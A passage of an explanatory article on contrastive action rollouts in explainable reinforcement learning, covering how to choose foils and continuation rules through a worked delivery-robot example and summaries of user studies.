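# Choosing foils, horizons and levels of detail for contrastive action rollouts

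## What a contrastive rollout is and which choices it involves

A contrastive action rollout explains a single decision by an automated agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a controller that shifts hire bikes between docking stations. When someone asks why the agent did one thing rather than another, a simulation plays out what follows from the action it took and from the alternative, and the answer is the difference between the two. The technique belongs to explainable reinforcement learning, a branch of AI research that tries to make sense of agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) pooled three surveys of that field and sorted the papers by what they were meant to explain. They counted 192 on an agent's general way of deciding, 105 on a single action and 11 on a sequence of actions. Contrastive rollouts explain single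 actions, although they do so by simulating sequences.

In an invented example small enough to work out by hand, a delivery robot stands at a junction with a parcel. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 20 for delivering the parcel. The corridor takes 6 steps and is safe. The ramp takes only 3, but at the second step there is a 10% chance of a fall, which deducts 40 points and ends the run. The robot could also wait, which adds 1 step to the journey, or go back to the last waypoint, which adds 4. It takes the corridor, and an observer who can see that the ramp is half as long asks why.

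### Fact and foil

The robot's turn into the corridor is the fact, and whatever the watcher compares it with is the foil. Both terms come from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which reviews research on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for an AI audience, adopted them. One of the review's main findings is that when people ask why an event happened, they almost always want to know why it happened instead of something else, usually something they had expected. They often leave that alternative unstated.

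Miller asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave it shut, but it doesn't help someone who wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would have been just as good a reason to do that.

Lipton's *Making a Difference* uses the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India has a famine while other countries with the same drought do not. The government's failure to build up food reserves might explain that. Both questions are about the same famine, but they have different foils. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, which Miller quotes, explaining why P rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of Q's not happening.

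The word "corresponding" limits which causes can explain a contrast. In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford. Monash had invited him and Oxford had not, so the invitation explains the contrast. His wish to be among good friends does not, because he had good friends in both places. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would not have explained why he went to Monash rather than to Oxford, though it would still have been one of the causes of his trip.

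The explanation for the robot's choice likewise depends on the foil. If the foil is the ramp, the difference is the corridor's safety. If the foil is waiting, the difference is one wasted step, because a robot that waits for a step and then takes the corridor is just as safe. If the foil is going back to the waypoint, the difference is four wasted steps. "The corridor leads to the customer" is true, and may well be among the causes of the robot's choice, but it doesn't explain why the robot rejected any of these alternatives, because they lead to the customer as well. So a builder can simulate everything correctly and still tell the watcher nothing useful, by comparing the corridor with waiting when the watcher had the ramp in mind.

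Sometimes the watcher asks only "why the corridor?" and leaves the foil unspoken. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which deals with programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, combines the answers for all the valid foils. A valid foil is something the agent did not do but could have done in place of the fact. This reading is more modest than "why the corridor rather than not the corridor?", which is no help because, as Miller reports, Lipton showed that a full answer would have to list every cause of the fact. For the robot, the combined answer would cite the safety, the one step and the four steps together. Such an answer is tolerable with three alternatives but would not be with three hundred.

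A contrastive rollout needs a foil because it includes a second simulation, and someone has to decide what that simulation shows. Why-questions in general may not all have foils. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some questions, typically those people ask out of curiosity, call for an unbroken causal account of the fact alone.

Naming a foil also helps, in Lipton's description, by focusing the question and fixing part of the past. There are many ways of not taking the corridor, and "the ramp" picks out one. The explainer should also hold constant whatever the fact and the foil have in common. Rollouts do this by starting both simulations from the same state, with the robot at the same junction carrying the same parcel, and changing only the action.

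Lipton leaves one difficulty open. A fact and its foil usually differ in several ways at once, and some differences can favour the fact while others favour the foil. The ramp, for example, is faster but more dangerous. Deciding which difference outweighs the other requires a common scale, which reinforcement learning provides.

### Rewards, returns and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent and its environment interact in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which for the robot means where it stands and whether it still has the parcel. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state that may depend partly on chance, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The robot's rewards are −1 for each step, +20 for delivery and −40 for a fall. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A policy can be as simple as a lookup table,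 but in many modern agents it is a neural network, and nobody can tell why it made a decision by reading its parameters.

The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, counted from a given moment. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so a discounting agent gets a higher return by reaching the reward sooner. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts. The robot does not discount (γ is 1), so its return is the sum of its rewards. Six steps along the corridor contribute −6 and delivery contributes 20, for a return of 14.

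The ramp's return varies between attempts. Nine times in ten, the robot arrives after three steps with 17 points. One time in ten, it loses points for two steps, falls, and ends with −42. The average over many attempts is 0.9 × 17 + 0.1 × (−42), or 11.1.

The state value, V, is the expected return from a state when the agent follows its policy. The action value, Q, is the expected return from taking a particular action first and following the policy after that. The policy always takes the corridor at the junction, so V and Q for the corridor are both 14 there. The other action values depend on what the robot does next. The figures below assume that it continues uphill after starting on the ramp and takes the corridor after waiting or going back.

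| First action | What follows | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Delivery | 6 | 14 |
| Ramp | Delivery (90%) or a fall (10%) | 3 or 2 | 17 or −42; 11.1 on average |
| Wait | Corridor, then delivery | 7 | 13 |
| Go back | Corridor, then delivery | 10 | 10 |

The corridor beats the ramp by 2.9 points. This difference weighs speed against danger as the robot's rewards do, but a watcher told only the difference would not learn that the robot might fall. A rollout, which is a simulated sequence of states and actions from a given starting state, can show events such as a fall. Generating one requires a simulator, which produces the next state from the current state and action. The simulator may be the exact environment, such as the code of a video game, or a learned world model, which predicts the next state from past experience. The rollouts that begin with the fact form one branch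 of the comparison, and those that begin with the foil form the other.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) gives a reason why a predicted future can explain an agent's choice. Whereas an image classifier, for example, treats each picture as a separate case, a reinforcement learning agent reaches its next state because of the action it has just taken. A chain of states and actions therefore carries information about what causes what, and someone can use it to relate an action to a distant goal.

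A contrastive rollout also needs to show where its two branches differ. Miller criticizes most of the AI work on contrastive questions for giving two complete explanations, one for the fact and one for the foil, without identifying the differences between them. The same criticism would apply to two videos of the robot, one in the corridor and one on the ramp, if viewers had to spot the difference unaided.

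### Changing the action and changing the state

Researchers also use the word "counterfactual" for an explanation that runs in the opposite direction. A contrastive rollout keeps the state and changes the action. The other kind changes the state until the agent would act differently. For the robot it might be: "if the chance of a fall had been 5% or less, the robot would have taken the ramp." (With a chance p of falling, the ramp's expected return is 17 − 59p. That passes 14 when p drops below about 5.1%, and a robot that always takes the action with the highest expected return would switch there.)

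*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) introduces EARL, a software library for explanations of this second kind. The paper tests it on a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations, where an agent decides how many bikes to move and between which stations. For each of 100 states in which the choice of action mattered a lot, four methods searched for a similar state where the agent would have made a different transfer. Each method found one 99% of the time. The paper's opening example, however, is closer to a rollout: a walking robot justifies a left turn by showing that it would have fallen into a hole if it had gone straight.

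The two kinds answer different questions and have different weaknesses. Finding an altered state means reasoning backward from a different choice to circumstances that would have led to it. Lipton agrees with David Lewis that counterfactuals running backward in time tend to be much vaguer than those running forward. Many altered states would lead to the different choice, and some of them could never occur. In the bike-sharing test, one method used a neural network to turn the real state directly into an altered one, and only 82% of its results stayed within basic limits such as the number of bikes a station can hold. The figure was 100% for the three methods that searched among states the agent could reach. A contrastive rollout starts from the state the agent was in, so its starting point is always possible.

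"Counterfactual comparison" has a narrower sense again: what happened, set against what would have happened under the same chance events.

### Consequences and reasons

A rollout shows what would follow from an action, which may not be what the agent computed when it chose that action. On its own, a contrastive rollout is therefore what Miller calls a justification, which gives reasons to think a decision is good, rather than an explanation of the process that produced the decision.

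Suppose three robots all take the corridor instead of the ramp. The first simulates both routes before it moves, gets expected returns of 14 for the corridor and 11.1 for the ramp, and picks the higher one. The second fell on the ramp several times in training, and its network now steers it into the corridor without predicting anything. An engineer programmed the third never to use slopes. The rollouts are identical for all three. They meet Lipton's condition for the first robot, because they show something that made the difference to its choice, but not for the third. If someone resurfaces the ramp and the chance of a fall drops to 1%, the ramp's expected return rises to about 16.4. A watcher who took the rollouts as the third robot's reasons would now expect it to use the ramp, but it would keep using the corridor.

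### The choices, in order

The question "what if the robot had taken the ramp?" concerns what would have happened next, and it is fairly definite for a counterfactual. The builder of the explanation still has a good deal to decide, and two builders with the same robot and simulator can give the watcher quite different impressions. The order of the choices below matters because earlier ones constrain later ones. For instance, the builder has to decide what the robot does in the foil before deciding how long to simulate it.

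1. Which foil to show. The ramp, waiting and going back are all open to the robot, and each brings out a different merit of the corridor.
2. How the agent behaves after the foil's first action. Having waited one step, the robot might take the corridor or go on waiting. The rule that decides this is the continuation rule. It can come from the agent's own policy or from the person asking: *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) describes a method that derives a whole foil policy from the user's question.
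3. How many steps to simulate after the decision, which is the horizon. If both branches stop after three steps, the ramp has usually earned its 20 points and the corridor has earned nothing.
4. Whether chance events fall the same way in both branches or afresh in each.
5. How to present outcomes that vary. A single simulated trip up the ramp will most likely end in a quick delivery, and a watcher who sees only that trip will think the robot chose badly.
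6. How much detail to show. The builder can display the robot's position at every step, or a summary such as "three steps shorter, with a one in ten chance of a fall". Whoever writes the summary also decides which events it is able to mention.

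## Choosing the alternative action to show

The delivery robot has three alternatives to the corridor, and a builder who shows only one needs a rule for picking it. The robot's action values are 14 for the corridor, 13 for waiting, 11.1 for the ramp and 10 for going back. The watcher is wondering about the ramp, which ranks second among the three alternatives, so a rule that picks the best or worst alternative won't show it.

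A builder can get a foil in at least seven ways:

| Source of the foil | What the builder needs | Question it answers | Foil at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The watcher's question | A way to ask, and a way to match the words to an action | Why not the action I had in mind? | Ramp |
| Second-best action | Action values | Which alternative does the agent value most? | Waiting |
| Worst action | Action values | How much could a bad choice cost here? | Going back |
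| Largest difference in outcome | Rollouts of every alternative and a measure of difference | Which alternative would change the most? | Going back or the ramp, depending on the measure |
| Standard or guideline action | A written rule or a usual practice | Why depart from normal practice? | Ramp, if the rule is "take the shortest open route" |
| Predicted expectation | Records of what people chose in similar situations | Why not do what most people would do? | Ramp, if most people pick the shortest route |
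| Random action | A list of possible actions | Nobody's in particular | Any of the three |

### Letting the watcher name the foil

Asking is the surest way to find out which alternative a watcher has in mind, but people often don't name one. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, collected 168 questions from 15 people who had watched videos of three computer-generated plans. All but 11 were why-questions. In 35 questions, people asked why the plan used one action rather than another that they named. In 75, they asked why the plan used an action at all.

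Krarup and colleagues turn such questions into constraints. Their system bans the action, plans again and compares the new plan with the old one. At the robot's junction, the result depends on how long the ban lasts. If the builder bans the corridor for only one step, the robot's best choice is to wait and then take it. If the ban covers the whole journey, waiting or going back would only delay taking the ramp, so the ramp becomes the foil. The longer ban is probably closer to what someone means by "why the corridor?"

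Even a direct question can leave the foil ambiguous. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied, "That's where the money is." Krarup and colleagues point out that this explains why he robbed banks rather than other things, but not why he robbed them rather than leaving them alone. A system can state the foil in its answer ("compared with taking the ramp, ...") so that the watcher can correct the foil if it is wrong.

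Several methods already accept a foil from the user. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes some that compare the agent's action with the user's proposal by, for example, the probability of reaching a certain state. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model so that people can describe foils in ordinary words, including words such as "aggressive" or "conservative" that don't correspond to any single action. This is convenient, but if someone asks why the robot wasn't bolder at a junction, the foil depends on how the language model interprets "bolder" there.

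Asking the watcher works when they are present, have time, and know roughly what the agent could have done. It doesn't work for a video the builder prepares in advance, or for a newcomer who doesn't know there is a ramp.

### From a named foil to an altered state

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) hold that an explanation should go beyond what the watcher already knows or can infer about the foil, so their system instead shows the state in which the agent would have chosen the watcher's foil.

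This takes two learned models. The forward world model predicts the next state from the current state and the foil. The reverse world model then uses that next state and the foil to predict a state that could have come before. Singh and colleagues train both models on the same experience, but the reverse model gets it in reverse order. Since this experience comes from the agent's own behaviour, the reconstructed state should resemble those in which the agent does take the foil. A watcher who asked about the ramp might see a picture of the same junction with a freshly resurfaced ramp.

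In the experiment, 70 people tried to work out why a simulated robot in a game world had failed to make coffee or had made it inefficiently. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or obstructed one object. Everyone saw a video of the attempt and four snapshots from it. For 37 people, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the robot had expected. This group identified the cause 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the other 33 people. Guessing would have been right one time in 16. In the hardest scenario, where the researchers removed an object that the recipe didn't need, 27% of those with the images identified the cause, compared with 3% of those without.

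That is a large effect, but it gives little guidance on how to choose a foil. The method is meant for foils that users name, but the researchers chose the foils before the experiment. They also trained the agents on one unchanging layout, so that moving a single object would make them fail and leave one clear cause to find. No group saw a rollout of the foil, so the study doesn't show whether an altered state helps people more than a contrastive rollout would.

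### Ranking the alternatives by the agent's own values

When the user has not asked about a specific alternative, the system can choose one automatically using the agent's action values. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, show the second-best action, which they assume is the most relevant alternative, and leave the worst action and user-selected ones for future work. This rule takes little computation and needs no information about the user. It suits a developer who wants to know how close a decision was, particularly when the agent has only a few actions and they lead to clearly different outcomes.

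At the junction, the rule produces an accurate but almost useless rollout in which the robot stands still for one step and then takes the corridor. This is likely to happen elsewhere too, because briefly delaying a good action usually loses little reward and so ranks high. The problem gets worse when actions are continuous, as with a steering angle. If the best angle is 10 degrees, the runner-up is a tiny fraction of a degree away. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the method of Amitai and colleagues handles only discrete actions and picks its foils by a heuristic. A builder could require the foil to differ by at least 20 degrees, say, but would then be deciding by hand what counts as a real alternative.

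The worst action at the junction is going back, which scores 4 points less than taking the corridor. This foil is useful for judging whether a decision matters. If even the worst action is nearly as good as the best, the choice makes little difference. The foil is a poor test of whether the agent chose well, since almost any choice looks sensible next to the worst one.

An extreme foil can still be useful for probing an agent. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which generates altered game images rather than rollouts, includes *Space Invaders* examples whose target action is the complete opposite of the agent's. One of the agents couldn't see the laser cannon, and, as one would expect, its altered images left the cannon in place even for these opposite actions.

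A builder can also simulate every alternative and show the one whose outcome differs most from the fact. This requires a measure of difference. Amitai and colleagues have one, which they use to pick out the decisions most worth showing, and it would work for ranking foils too. They run both branches for k steps and compare the values of the states where the branches end:

difference = |V(state after k steps of the fact branch) − V(state after k steps of the foil branch)|

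Suppose k is 2. After two steps in the corridor, the robot has four steps left, so its state value is 16. If it waited first, it has five left, for a value of 15 and a difference of 1. If it went back, it has eight left, for a value of 12 and a difference of 4. If it took the ramp, nine times in ten it has one step left, for a value of 19 and a difference of 3. One time in ten it has fallen and the run is over, so the value is 0 and the difference is 16. Going back therefore has the largest difference in nine comparisons out of ten, and the ramp has the largest in the tenth.

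The choice of foil here depends on a single random event and on the measure, which leaves out points the robot has already won or lost, including the 40 it loses in a fall. If the builder instead compared the chances of a fall, they would choose the ramp every time, because it is the only alternative that involves any risk. Since choosing the measure can amount to choosing the foil, this rule fits best when the builder knows which kind of difference the watcher cares about, such as injuries or late deliveries.

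### Guidelines and predicted expectations

Where a workplace has a standard procedure, the builder can use that as the foil. If the site manual tells robots to take the shortest open route, and that route was the ramp, a supervisor will want to know why the robot didn't take it. This works only for people who know the standard, such as the professionals who work there. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, suggest using guideline actions as foils in medicine, and cite earlier work in which clinicians wanted AI systems to compare their suggestions with existing standards of care.

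Their own method for situations without a guideline is to predict what a person would have chosen and use that as the foil. To do this for the robot, a builder might ask a few hundred people to pick routes at different junctions and fit a model to their choices. If people cared a lot about distance and little about slopes, the model would predict the ramp here.

Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea on exercise advice. Participants read about a fictional person, such as a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and chose the best of seven exercises for them. The researchers had worked with a kinesiology expert to score the exercises on intensity, goals and preferences. They fitted one model to the expert's choices to learn how much weight each factor deserved, and another to crowdworkers' choices to learn how much weight ordinary people gave it. The foil was the exercise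 that the crowdworker model scored highest, excluding the AI's recommendation. For the 62-year-old, the AI recommended pilates and the foil was resistance training. Participants read in the explanation that many people would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

The analysis covered 628 people, each assigned at random to one of five conditions. They made 5 choices alone, then 14 in their assigned condition, then 5 more alone. The researchers measured learning by scores on the last 5 choices, adjusted for scores on the first 5. The simulated AI was right 71.4% of the time, and the researchers recorded how often people followed it when it was wrong.

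| Condition | Later unaided accuracy | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Contrast with a random foil | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| No AI | 0.32 | – |

People who had seen predicted foils did significantly better than those who had seen one-sided explanations, which gave only the reasons for the AI's choice. The gap between predicted and random foils was only 6 percentage points and marginally significant (p = 0.09), so the evidence that the choice of foil matters is much weaker than the evidence that this kind of contrast helps. The researchers think random foils did well because there were only six other exercises, and most of them met at least some of the fictional person's needs. A random foil for an agent with thousands of possible actions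 would usually be absurd, so random foils are useful mainly as experimental baselines.

More surprisingly, foils taken from people's own answers were no better than predicted ones, even though they came directly from what each person had in mind. The two did not differ significantly. People who had to answer first and then read why the AI's choice was better also felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI, although enjoyment of the task didn't differ significantly between conditions. A builder who wants to ask watchers for a foil should probably invite a question rather than require an answer and then correct it.

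The people in this experiment received advice on choices they were making themselves. They didn't watch an agent act, and no choice was part of a sequence. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people watching a robot would also learn more from the foil they were likely to have in mind, though that seems reasonable to expect.

### When the comparison gets in the way

An earlier experiment, which did involve agents, found no benefit from contrast. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, asked people to predict the next move of a character in a 20-by-20 maze. A small decision tree described the character's whole policy. In the complete version, every branch ended in a move. In the contrastive version, some branches ended in "same as Alice", and participants had to remember Alice's rule, which was to go up in one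 half of the maze, down in the other, and stay put if blocked.

People answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large and when the complete tree was smaller. They also found small complete trees easier. When the contrastive tree was about half the size of the complete one, it wasn't significantly faster or easier to use. Accuracy didn't differ significantly in any condition. The researchers suspect that keeping Alice's rule in mind took extra effort, though they couldn't confirm it. When tested halfway through, 98% of participants could apply the rule correctly, so forgetting it wasn't the problem.

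A contrastive rollout avoids some of this effort because it shows the foil on the screen. It also explains one decision rather than a whole policy. But participants had to learn Alice's rule for the experiment because they didn't already expect it, and a rollout's foil can be just as unfamiliar. If a watcher has never thought of going back to the waypoint, the builder has to explain that the robot could do so before explaining that it would have been a bad idea.

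Later studies of contrastive explanations have mixed results. *ACTER* (2024) explains an agent's failures by changing its earlier actions. Users rated these explanations higher on every measure of quality, but the explanations didn't help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures. High ratings alone therefore don't show that a foil was a good choice.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reports an experiment in which 104 people judged explanations from a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones (median 3.5 versus 3.0 out of 5 for the pancake robot), but not significantly more than no explanation.

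In one of the scenarios where people preferred the full explanation, the foil may not have been the alternative they had in mind. The robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the foil was flipping it by tossing. The contrastive explanation left out that the pancake was ready to flip, since that reason applied equally to tossing. Someone who had expected the robot to wait another minute would have needed that reason. The paper offers this only as a plausible account of the result, but it fits Lipton's point that the foil determines which causes are relevant. The paper advises letting users name the foil.

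### Foils that make the agent look good

A foil can be possible, correctly simulated and still misleading. Suppose again that someone resurfaces the ramp and its true expected return rises to 16.4. The robot still has its old action values, so it keeps taking the corridor for 14 points. A builder who shows the second-best action by those values will compare the corridor with waiting, and one who shows the worst action will compare it with going back. The corridor looks better in both comparisons, so people who see them won't learn that the robot is making a mistake by not taking the ramp.

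To catch it, the builder has to pick the foil without relying on the agent's judgment. One way is to run every alternative in a simulator that includes the new ramp surface and show the one with the highest return, even if it beats the fact. This method is only as reliable as the simulator, and learned models tend to be less accurate on actions the agent rarely takes.

In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, when the simulated AI was wrong, it recommended the most popular wrong answer, and the foil was the next most popular wrong answer. People were then comparing two bad options, and they followed the AI 58% of the time, as often as people with one-sided explanations did. The researchers had thought that seeing a second option might make people more sceptical of bad advice, and they suspect it didn't because the second option was even worse. They leave it to future work to test a foil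 that is better than the AI's choice. That experiment is probably more important for anyone who wants explanations to expose an agent's errors.

A company that wants its robot to look clever can try several foils and publish the one that performs worst. Fixing the selection rule before running the rollouts makes this harder, as does stating the rule next to the result, as in "compared with going back, the robot's lowest-valued option".

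Some foils are weak because they differ only trivially from the chosen action. If the watcher asks about such a foil, the builder should still show it and state how small the difference is. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) observe in *Bridging the Gap* that when a user's alternative is as good as the agent's plan, the agent could switch to it and lose nothing. In that case, the explanation shouldn't include an invented reason for preferring the original.

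### Foils that cannot happen

Watchers also ask about things the agent couldn't have done. Suppose a watcher asks why the robot didn't use the lift. The robot has no access card, so there is nothing to simulate after the first action. Some simulators leave the agent where it is when it tries an impossible move. The foil branch would then show the robot standing still beside the lift, and the watcher might wrongly conclude that the lift is slow.

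Sreedharan and colleagues ran into this behaviour in the video games they used for testing, so they added a layer of code that counted any action with no effect on the agent's state as a failure. (A builder who copied this for the delivery robot would have to make an exception for waiting.) Their system handles impossible and costly foils separately. For an impossible foil, it reports a condition that the action required but that wasn't met. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for instance, the character can't move left while there is a skull on its left. For a possible but costly foil, the system reports a minimum cost. In one example, attacking the skull would cost at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

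The system finds the missing condition by elimination. It starts with a list of concepts that people use to describe the game and keeps those that were absent when the action failed. Then it samples states where the action works. If a concept is absent from one of these states, the action can't depend on it, so the system removes it from the list.

For the lift, the list might begin with "has an access card", "battery above half" and "not carrying a parcel". One successful trip with a low battery rules out the battery condition, and one with a parcel rules out the parcel condition. If successful trips rule out every concept, the real condition wasn't on the list, and the system needs to ask people for more concepts. In a small user study, 19 of 20 responses favoured the missing condition over a message that only pointed out the failed action, and 14 of 20 favoured the minimum cost over a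 list of exact costs for each action.

A watcher who asks for something impossible may still want part of it. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a planning assistant for a fire chief who wants to send both small and big engines to a fire, not knowing that the scenario's rules forbid it. The assistant can explain what the chief has misunderstood. It can also offer the feasible plan that keeps as much of the request as possible, point out which actions conflict, or list the largest combinations of the requested actions that would work and let the chief choose. The assistant can thus use the foil to learn what the chief prefers as well as what the chief got wrong. It concentrates on showing that a foil is impossible and doesn't rule out plans that are merely suboptimal, since the chief may have good reasons for wanting one.

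### Showing more than one foil

Some questions cover several foils at once. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) calls "Why isn't the ramp in the plan?" a partial foil, because it covers every plan that includes the ramp, whether that means going up at once, waiting first, or going back and then returning to it. The builder can usually show the best of these plans, because if it is worse than taking the corridor, so are the others.

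A builder may also need several foils because the watcher hasn't said anything or the audience is mixed. It makes sense to choose foils that differ from the fact in different ways. Waiting and going back both only delay the robot, so a watcher who has seen one learns little from the other. The ramp saves time but adds danger, so showing the ramp and waiting covers most of what there is to know about this decision. Someone checking the robot for mistakes would also want to see the action with the highest simulated return, unless it is already one of those two.

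More foils also mean more work for the watcher. In pilot studies, Amitai and colleagues found that adding comparisons to a summary made the study longer and more mentally demanding, and they settled on four. Their comparisons came from different moments rather than showing several foils for one decision, but the burden is probably similar.

It may be better to show one foil and let the watcher ask for the next, as *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes for explaining plans. The first foil can be whatever the watcher named. If the watcher hasn't named one, the builder can choose it using a guideline or a prediction, or use the second-best action when nothing is known about the watcher. After seeing the robot fall on the ramp, a watcher may well ask why it didn't wait for someone to help it up the slope, which no ranking of the robot's four actions would have suggested.

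## Deciding how the agent behaves after the alternative action

When an observer asks "why not the ramp?", they name one action, but the robot needs three to get across. The simulator needs a way to choose the other two before it can continue.

Suppose the robot has taken one step up the ramp. If it carries on, it has a 90% chance of delivering the parcel two steps later and gaining 18 more points, and a 10% chance of falling on the next step and losing 41, which averages 12.1. If it steps back to the junction and takes the corridor, it needs seven more steps and gains 13. A robot that follows its own policy therefore turns back, and the watcher sees it step onto the ramp, step off again and go down the corridor. Including the first step, this trip returns 12, while a robot that commits to crossing the ramp returns 11.1 on average and sometimes falls.

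Both are accurate simulations of a robot that "took the ramp", so a foil is incomplete until the builder has chosen a continuation rule. (Q has the agent's own policy built in as its continuation rule, so the ramp's Q for this robot is strictly 12, and 11.1 is the value of a committed crossing.) Builders mostly use one of these three rules:

| Continuation rule | Question it answers | What the robot does | Return |
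|---|---|---|---|
| Force one action, then follow the agent's policy | What would this agent do next if it took this action? | Steps onto the ramp, backs out, takes the corridor | 12 |
| Force a sequence or a whole plan | What if the agent saw this plan through? | Crosses, with a 10% chance of a fall | 11.1 on average |
| Follow a foil policy that fades into the agent's own | What if the agent leaned towards this action for a while? | Depends on how the foil policy fades | Depends on the settings |

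### Forcing one action

Amitai and colleagues force a single action in their program COViz, short for "Counterfactual Outcome Visualization". It works like this:

1. Run the agent in a simulator. At each state, save the state and look up the agent's preferred action and the foil, which is normally the second-best action.
2. Force the agent to take the foil.
3. Let the agent follow its policy until the foil branch is k steps long, and record the states it reaches. In the pseudocode, the forced action counts as the first of the k steps.
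4. Restore the saved state, take the preferred action, and repeat the process at the next state.
5. When the simulations are over, pair each foil branch with what the agent really went on to do from the same state.
6. Rank the decisions by the difference in V between the last states of the two branches, and show the highest-ranked ones.

The researchers ran 200 highway simulations of each agent, with k set to 7. An 80-step run then needs 560 extra simulated steps, but the builder can compute them all in advance.

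Amitai and colleagues also tried picking decisions by their Q gap, the difference in Q between the agent's preferred action and its second-best or worst action. This worked badly because, at the decisions with the largest gaps, the agent returned to its original path after the forced action, making the two branches almost identical. A large Q gap means that the agent loses a lot by deviating, so it has good reason to go straight back. A car that strongly prefers the right-hand lane, for instance, will return there as soon as it can. They note that the effect depends on the domain, since some deviations are easy to reverse and others impossible.

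Ranking by the last states tends to avoid such decisions, because branches that have rejoined usually end in states of similar value. But this only helps when the builder can choose which decisions to show. Someone who asks about the junction will still see the robot step on and off the ramp. The ranking also favours decisions that are hard to undo, so viewers may overestimate how much the agent's choices usually matter.

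### When the branches rejoin

The robot's return to the corridor is a case of reconvergence, in which the foil branch gets back to nearly the same states as the fact branch. Researchers had described the problem before COViz existed, in work on planners, which are programs that choose a sequence of actions in advance. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) proposes inserting the user's action into a plan and replanning from there, and points out that the planner might undo the action. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) adds that undoing the action may well be the most efficient option, but that this doesn't show the user whether a real alternative exists or how good it is.

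Both papers suggest forbidding the planner to revisit the state where the user's action was inserted. This works well at the junction, because a robot that can't return has to cross the ramp, and nobody needs to write out the crossing in advance. But the builder has to define "the same state" loosely. If the state includes a clock or a battery level, the robot can go back to the junction and the planner will treat it as a new state.

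The foil can also rejoin the original plan later, despite the ban. When it does, Fox and colleagues suggest comparing the costs of the two routes up to the point where they meet, which is a sensible way to report any reconvergence. For the robot, the explanation would be, "If it had stepped onto the ramp, it would have turned back and taken two extra steps." This is true and more useful than showing two long videos of the same corridor.

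To do this automatically, the builder needs a way to detect reconvergence. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) compare two agents by running both from states where they disagree. They introduced the last-state ranking partly because agents can disagree strongly and then reconverge with little consequence, as when one car overtakes on the left and another on the right. They also exclude comparisons in which both agents are in the same state one step before the end.

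A check like that wouldn't detect that the robot follows the same route in both branches, because the foil branch is two steps behind. After two steps, the robot in the fact branch is in the corridor with a state value of 16, and the robot in the foil branch is back at the junction with a value of 14. The values still differ by 2 while both are in the corridor. It's better to compare each state in the foil branch with every state in the fact branch, regardless of when they occur. Seven of the eight states that the robot reaches after the decision in the foil branch are also in the fact branch, and the only new one is the bottom of the ramp.

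Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, use a distance measure that a builder could adapt for this. It finds the closest match between the states and actions of two runs, using the agent's position, the action it took and the arrangement of other objects. They prefer foils with a small distance from the original because these are easier to compare. However, a distance close to zero suggests that the foil barely differs from the original.

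Once the two branches match exactly, they will stay identical if the policy depends only on the state and both the policy and the environment are deterministic. If the match is only approximate, the builder should wait for several matches in a row before treating the branches as merged, because they can pass through similar states and then separate again.

### When the agent continues badly

Even if the agent doesn't turn back, its own policy may be a poor guide to how good the alternative was. A forced action can put it in a state it rarely or never reached in training. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, had agents take over partway through successful runs by other agents trained for the same task. One task was to control a simulated humanoid without letting it fall. Agents trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm, failed 3.9% of the time in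 regular tests but 81.6% of the time when they took over from other PPO agents. Each agent had learned to balance in its own posture and often couldn't recover from another agent's. With a four-legged robot, which is harder to tip over, PPO agents failed only 3.5% of the time after a takeover.

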